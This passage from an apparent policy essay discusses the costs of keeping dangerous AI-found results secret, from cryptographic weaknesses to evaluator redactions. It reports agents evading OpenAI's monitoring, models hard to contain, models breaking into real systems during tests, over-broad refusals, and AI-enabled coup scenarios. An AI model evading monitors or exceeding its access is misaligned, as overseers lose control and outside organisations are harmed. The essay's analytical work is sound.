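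Some of the people with advance knowledge also talked. On 30 November the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi confirmed that he had a copy of the research and called the result very significant. To calm the markets, he added that it did not appear to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum (The Block, *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin*, 2026). He was right, and his remark probably did some good. But every system that a trusted reader rules out leaves fewer for outsiders to suspect, so the same reassurance would have been riskier if the result had been dangerous. After the papers came out, Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to people like him.

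The head of one cryptocurrency company dismissed the lattice research as a "nothingburger". Two days later the US government issued a warning about a different discovery.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption in use today. A US official said these were not the lattice findings. In a second statement, the NSA and two other agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Neither statement named the affected systems.

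Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research or confine it to small teams. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the request came before the rumours and that the teams would have coordinated closely with the agency. This would have limited both who could look for new attacks and who could read about the known ones.

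OpenAI and Anthropic explained in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

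The companies therefore combined audience restriction, which helps protect the report from theft, with output filtering, because customers could still ask a public model to look for the same weakness. Neither measure affects a rival's model. A chatbot that suddenly refused questions about only one kind of key would show attackers where to look. A filter on attacks against all widely used cryptography reveals less, but it also hinders more researchers who are trying to make cryptography safer.

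By 5 December the companies had not published the methods, named the affected systems or revealed how much an attack would cost. The public knew that the weaknesses existed, that AI had found them and that organisations should replace older cryptography quickly. In Bostrom's terms, the idea had become public while the data stayed secret. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". A hostile government's mathematicians therefore have little reason to doubt that searching for the weaknesses is worthwhile.

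Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is a bad sign for secrecy because it suggests that others with good enough models could find them too. The two companies may not have found exactly the same weaknesses, and both are ahead of most possible rivals. But according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the US agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar capabilities eventually.

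Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, tried to sound urgent without alarming people. He wrote that "we're not doomed", that the researchers had been responsible, and that there was time before anyone released the techniques, but that "this is no longer a drill". WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare moved its deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information". Sabah reports that shares in cybersecurity companies rose and cryptocurrency prices swung sharply.

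### What the preparations revealed

When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate, a digital document that shows the site is genuine. Organisations called certification authorities sign these certificates with their secret keys. Someone who worked out an authority's key could forge certificates and impersonate any site.

Within two days of the NSA's warning, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser would stop trusting authorities whose keys use P-256, one of the standard elliptic curves (equations from which computers can construct keys). Google gave no reason beyond "increased urgency". According to Sabah, Google was one of several companies that had received briefings, so outsiders could treat its choice as a clue.

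| What people did | What outsiders might infer | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare brought its deadline forward by two years | The danger could arrive sooner than the company had expected | AI is advancing quickly in general |
| OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027 | The discoverers do not trust older cryptography to last | They want others to follow their example |
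| Google set a date for dropping P-256 authorities | The weakness affects P-256 or similar curves | The NSA had stopped recommending P-256 in 2015 |
| Google's certificate service made RSA, an older system, its default | RSA is in less immediate danger | RSA was the easiest replacement available |

Suppose an outsider initially thinks the weakness is equally likely to affect P-256, RSA or something else. They estimate an 80% chance that Google would drop P-256 if P-256 were weak, and a 10% chance otherwise. After Google announces that it is dropping P-256, the probability that P-256 is weak rises from one third to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much one public decision can reveal.

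Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also began to move away from P-256, but nobody had told it what the discoveries were. It had worked out from the public statements that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system. Its decision was mostly another outsider's guess, so it should have moved the first outsider's estimate much less than a second, equally strong and independent clue, which would have raised the estimate to 97%.

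CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that several cryptographers also suspected P-256. Kobeissi cautioned that nothing the browser makers had done indicated they believed P-256 could be broken in practice today. Even if the suspicion is correct, an adversary would have learned only where to direct their effort, as Flyorov did when he noticed that the fission papers had stopped. They would still have to find the attack.

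The NSA gave away much less by advising everyone to replace all their older public-key cryptography, which would have been sensible whichever part was weak. Google could not do the same for certificates because no publicly trusted authority yet issued post-quantum ones, as Mozilla explains. Until they do, browser makers have to choose between older systems, and their choice shows which they trust least.

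Google could not have made the change secretly either, because it had to contact every affected authority, and website owners had to know which certificates to replace. About 173 million of the 629 million certificates that authorities issued in November came from issuers with P-256 keys, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

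People who must act on a vague warning also have good reasons to ask for more detail. Sabah reports that the companies that were briefed wanted more information from the government. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of Congress had already asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption. Each request is reasonable, but granting them all would let many more people see the answer.

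### Proving a discovery without explaining it

Someone who keeps a method secret is asking others to spend money without being able to check the method. Cryptographers have ways to prove that they know something without revealing it, but these can fail.

One way is to use a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Calculating the hash is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. A person can therefore publish a hash now and the text later to prove that they already had the text when they published the hash. Before the lattice papers came out, somebody with advance knowledge published the hash of the main paper's title. The Block identifies this person as Kobeissi, but Mowshowitz and Haberler.com's *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü* name Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano. By the next day a security researcher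 had found the title. Aaronson says the researcher guessed it with the help of AI models.

The hash function had not failed, but a guesser can hash each likely title and check for a match. A computer testing a million titles a second would get through a billion plausible ones in about 17 minutes. The usual precaution is to attach a long random number to the text before hashing it, so that a guesser would have to get the number right too.

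A hash can prove when somebody knew something, but not that it is true. Discoverers could prove that they can break a kind of key by solving a problem set by a sceptic. For example, the sceptic picks a secret number *x*, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and announces the remainder. If *x* is 6, then 5⁶ is 15,625 and the remainder is 8. Anyone can get from 8 back to 6 by trying every possibility, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to do this with suitable numbers hundreds of digits long. Elliptic curves pose a similar problem. A discoverer who returns the right *x* shows that they have a method, and the sceptic, who already knew *x*, learns nothing else.

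But a dishonest sceptic could send a bank's public key instead of one they had made themselves, and the discoverer would answer with the bank's secret key. Before answering, the discoverer should make the sceptic prove that they already know *x*. The sceptic can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s.

The sceptic picks a second secret number, *k*, and announces the remainder for 5*ᵏ*, which is 11 if *k* is 9. The discoverer then tosses a coin and asks for either *k* or *x* + *k*. If the sceptic replies that *x* + *k* is 15, the discoverer checks that 5¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as 11 × 8. Both leave 19. The reply does not reveal *x*, because *k* is random and the sceptic picks a new one for each round. A cheat who does not know *x* can prepare for only one of the two requests, so the chance of passing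 20 rounds is about one in a million.

HAWK's designers had published a weakened version of their scheme for people to attack, and Anthropic recovered working keys for two of the challenges. It also published the method, so it had nothing to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement about the other weaknesses offers no such demonstration. A public demonstration would confirm which system was weak, and a quick reply to a challenge would show that the attack took little computation. The companies could instead give a private demonstration to the engineers who run the main browsers and certification authorities, who could then vouch for the danger without knowing the method.

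### When the repair gives away the flaw

Software flaws are harder to repair secretly than mathematical ones, because anyone with both versions of the code can see what changed. On 21 October 2026 the NSA recommended critical patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A patch has to be public to reach that many websites, so attackers can study it too.

Suppose half of the remaining unprotected websites install a fix each day. If attackers need two days to turn the fix into a working attack, a quarter of the sites are still unprotected when the attacks begin. If a leak lets attackers prepare in advance, they can attack while all the sites are unprotected. A leak that reveals only that a fix is coming does less harm and may even help, because website owners can get ready to install it.

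Many flaws go unrepaired for much longer. In its July report on HAWK, Anthropic wrote that language models were finding so many bugs that the people who check and repair them were struggling to keep up. Until the maintainers of a program repair a flaw, everyone who knows about it has to keep it secret.

Replacing P-256 reveals less than changing PHP's code. The replacement shows attackers which curve to study, while the code change can lead them to the faulty lines.

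### Whether to keep looking

The NSA has not publicly explained its reported request. One argument for it is that each new attack a company discovers gives spies more to steal. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hackers, which could put any code-breaking methods they discover at risk. Keeping teams small would also reduce the number of people who could leak those methods.

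Goldwasser opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement and, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), appeared to be continuing their tests. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, likewise thinks researchers must use AI to find weaknesses before an adversary does.

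The disagreement depends on how an adversary would get the attack. Suppose a hostile government will discover it in 12 months without help, and defenders need nine months to replace the weak system. Defenders would finish three months early if the companies discovered the attack now, but three months late if the companies first paused for six months. But if the government could get the attack only by stealing it from the companies, the pause would protect people for as long as it lasted.

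Goldwasser's argument is a reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but it doesn't require publishing the methods. Other cryptographers want the companies to share more. Chris Peikert, another member of the review group, argues in Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* that uncertainty makes it harder to decide which schemes to trust and could drive people away from sound ones. The group has asked AI companies to reveal which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into their models' attacks, which would help engineers choose replacements. But if a company published its results for nine systems out of ten, people would suspect that the tenth was weak. The company could avoid this by giving the full list only to a few outside cryptographers, who would also have to keep it secret.

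ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios on the difficulty of warning people without causing panic or helping attackers. Issuing a general warning but withholding the methods is a reasonable compromise if people use the delay to prepare. For certificates, a delay may be enough, because once browsers stop trusting P-256 authorities, someone who learns to forge their signatures will find it much harder to impersonate a website.

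Encrypted messages need protection for longer. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording them in the hope of reading them later, and switching to a new system doesn't protect messages recorded under the old one. About half of Firefox's connections now use post-quantum encryption, which should keep recordings of them safe. If people send the last vulnerable messages in mid-2027 and the contents stay sensitive for five years, the attack would have to stay secret for about five and a half years from December 2026. With ten readers who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it each year, the survival model gives about a 55% chance of that if outsiders rediscover the attack an average of once a decade. The chance falls to about 0.4% if they rediscover it an average of once a year.

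## What harm does a small readership itself cause?

Restricting an answer to a few readers gives them an advantage over everybody else, and it leaves few people able to notice if those readers abuse the answer or get it wrong. It also shuts out people who need the answer to protect themselves. For example, if ten people kept an attack on encryption secret for five and a half years, they would protect messages that spies had recorded under the old system, but they would also be the only people able to read those messages during that time.

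### Power over everyone else

The 2012 oracle paper warned that a small group with the answers could gain power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this could happen even in an established democracy. It discusses AI systems that obey only one leader or have hidden loyalties, but the danger closest to audience restriction is what it calls exclusive access. A few people would control AI that is better than human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and nobody else would have anything to match it.

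One project might get far ahead of its rivals, for example because its AI speeds up its research. Or a chief executive or government official might keep the best model from most of their colleagues and say this was for security, which might be true. Outsiders couldn't tell from a rule limiting the model to six people whether the person who made the rule feared spies or was planning a coup.

A group small enough to keep an AI's dangerous answers secret could also keep a conspiracy secret. Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it. A plot of 100 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 77%.

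There is some evidence that a developer's private models can increase its lead. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with most of the acceleration due to AI. Human researchers still control the work, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the best released ones. But comparing released models cannot show how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

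Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, along with rules against misuse and checks for hidden loyalties. If one faction used its model to find a way into an army's computers, another institution with the same model could find the weakness too and warn the army. But if the institutions also share dangerous answers, leaks become more likely. Suppose each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret each year. With twenty readers at one institution, the chance of a leak in a given year is about 2%. With twenty at each of ten institutions, it is about 18%. That added risk might be acceptable if sharing helps prevent a coup, but probably not if the secret is how to make a deadly virus.

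Institutions could instead share control of the questions without sharing all the answers. A legislative committee and an outside auditor might each see what a project's leaders want to ask, and either could block a question about how to disable the country's air force. Both would have to be independent of those leaders. A president who feared a coup by an AI company might install allies as the company's auditors, which would leave fewer people able to stop the president.

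Anthropic already monitors how its staff use AI, and its *Risk Report* (2026) describes this monitoring as part of its defence against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The report also argues that deliberately engineered misalignment, which presumably includes secret loyalties, poses little risk. But Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an instance in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. An auditor who relied on the monitoring records could not have checked what those agents did.

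### What insiders gain from a secret

People with no wish to seize power may still keep an answer secret for longer than necessary because they benefit from the secrecy. In *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay that Bostrom quotes, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argues that insiders gain status from secrets. Insiders whose status depends on a secret have a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing it, and few outsiders know enough to disagree.

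Kantrowitz took his title from Niels Bohr, who thought openness should be a democracy's best weapon. Openness also gives information to adversaries, so Kantrowitz defines the "weapon" as the net contribution of openness to a society's survival. He thinks this contribution is positive in the long run, even where secrecy is tempting in the short run. He gives little evidence of how large the gains and losses are, so his essay is more useful for understanding why a secret might last too long than for deciding when to end it.

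Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes a related abuse, in which an official claims inside knowledge, refuses to share it on alleged national security grounds, and says that anyone who knew it would agree with the official's decision. Citizens and most members of Congress then have to accept that decision. Quist argues that this can damage a government's credibility, and cites unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s.

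An AI developer that withholds evidence may also have mixed motives. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Either reason could have led to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

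A developer may also benefit from leaving doubts out of a public summary. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic thinks that AI improving itself may become a problem once AI doubles the pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up so far at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below double, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding double overall seemed plausible.

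METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, and nobody has shown that the company left out its doubts for its own benefit. But the public learned of those doubts only because an outsider had read the private version.

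Publishing everything can be worse because disclosure can help attackers first, as with the PHP repairs, even if it eventually makes everyone safer. An attacker may need only one working method, while defenders have to update every vulnerable system.

Kantrowitz's definition of openness allows some secrecy, because it covers only "the information needed for the making of public decisions". Voters deciding whether to pay for new encryption need to know that the old kind is weak and roughly how urgent the danger is, but not how to break it. McCandlish's problem is harder, because evidence of what is speeding up Anthropic's research would help the public judge the danger but also help a rival catch up.

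Setting a publication date would make it harder to keep a secret for the sake of status. Anthropic set its own 90-day deadline to report publicly on Project Glasswing. But a deadline does little to restrain the people who benefit from a secret if they can also postpone its publication.

### Mistakes that few people can find

Secrecy can also hide honest mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Its evidence included a survey of how people at the company used the models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about the risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

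If each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake, six readers have about a 47% chance of finding it between them, and sixty have a 99.8% chance. But no number of public readers can find the mistake if it is visible only in material that the public version leaves out.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's next risk report, whose internal version Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence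 suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose a mistake before the outsider reads it. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

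METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also found problems at OpenAI, where each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

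Evaluators who read a developer's secrets agree to limits on what they publish, and those limits varied considerably in 2026.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators could read | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI's devices and premises | A summary that OpenAI could redact, without disclosing the redactions |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Anything Anthropic did not veto or redact, though it did neither |
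| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research | A private risk report and other internal data, with staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |
| Six METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what an employee can read | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions |

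OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Evaluators need the right to disclose that a developer has redacted something. Otherwise, readers cannot distinguish a report whose worst finding was removed from one whose evaluators found nothing wrong. Even with that disclosure, readers cannot judge the missing material for themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations.

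Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while people have to rely on opaque judgement. Evaluators have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, so they cannot simply check a developer's figures against an agreed test. Two competent evaluators might read the same evidence and disagree, and outsiders who saw only their conclusions would not know why.

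A few people can also read only so much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants more of them as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

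More evaluators would find more mistakes, particularly if they used different methods, but each might also leak what they read. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about embedded evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Even so, someone adding a reader for a dangerous answer might do better to choose an outside sceptic than a colleague of the existing readers, who probably shares their assumptions.

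### The people left out

Several groups had reason to complain about being excluded in 2026. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Claude to defend itself, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the attempts. The US government's order in June cut off foreign engineers regardless of how trustworthy they were. Filters that Anthropic admitted were too broad kept useful answers from biologists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's classifiers are and that competitors use this as a selling point against Anthropic.

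Amodei defended the filters as necessary against biological weapons, even though they frustrated him as a biologist. He also defended the restriction on Mythos. Anthropic had models of that class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He wrote that Anthropic would have made more money by releasing the model to everyone, but that the delay let many companies secure their systems first. He conceded that Anthropic could have run the arrangement better.

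His account is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic restricted Mythos for profit. It is a weaker answer to an organisation that never got access, because Anthropic had chosen most of the companies that used the model to secure their systems.

How much outsiders lose depends on what the defenders with access repair. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no partner. But a partner has little reason to examine the software that a small water company wrote for its own pumps. The company would have to check that software without the model, or wait until the model became public and attackers could use it too.

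Even a fair-minded developer may end up excluding small organisations. Suppose a leak would do $1 billion of harm, and each reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one each year. Each reader then adds about $1 million a year in expected harm. An engineer at a large bank should get access if it would save the bank $20 million a year, but an equally trustworthy engineer at a water company should not if it would save the company only $50,000 a year.

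Small organisations can reduce this disadvantage by sharing readers. If 200 water companies hire the same security firm, and five of its staff use the model for all of them, the companies save $10 million a year and the five readers add $5 million in expected harm. Anthropic's rules for managed services already let a security firm work for clients similarly.

This is less useful for independent scientists, who usually have to see a result in detail to test it. Smaller countries may also be reluctant to depend on a foreign firm for their defence. The June order showed that a government can cut off a model's users abroad without accusing any of them of misuse.

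### Keeping the strongest models inside

The smallest readership a developer can easily arrange is its own staff. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reports that employees used it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October.

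On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

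An internal-only model would be harder for criminals to misuse, and its developer would not need a filter good enough for a billion users. But the developer could keep using it to build more capable models, and outsiders would know only what the developer or its evaluators were willing and able to publish about those models. Customers and independent researchers could not test the internal model themselves. Giving embedded evaluators wider access would help with that, but nobody else could use the model to defend their systems.

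OpenAI responded to the Axios report that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

The four incidents Anthropic investigated support its point. In each, Anthropic's models were taking part in a cybersecurity test and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, they were connected, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. One incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, the month before its release. Restricting who could read its answers would not have protected the organisation it broke into, because the harm came from what the model did during the test.
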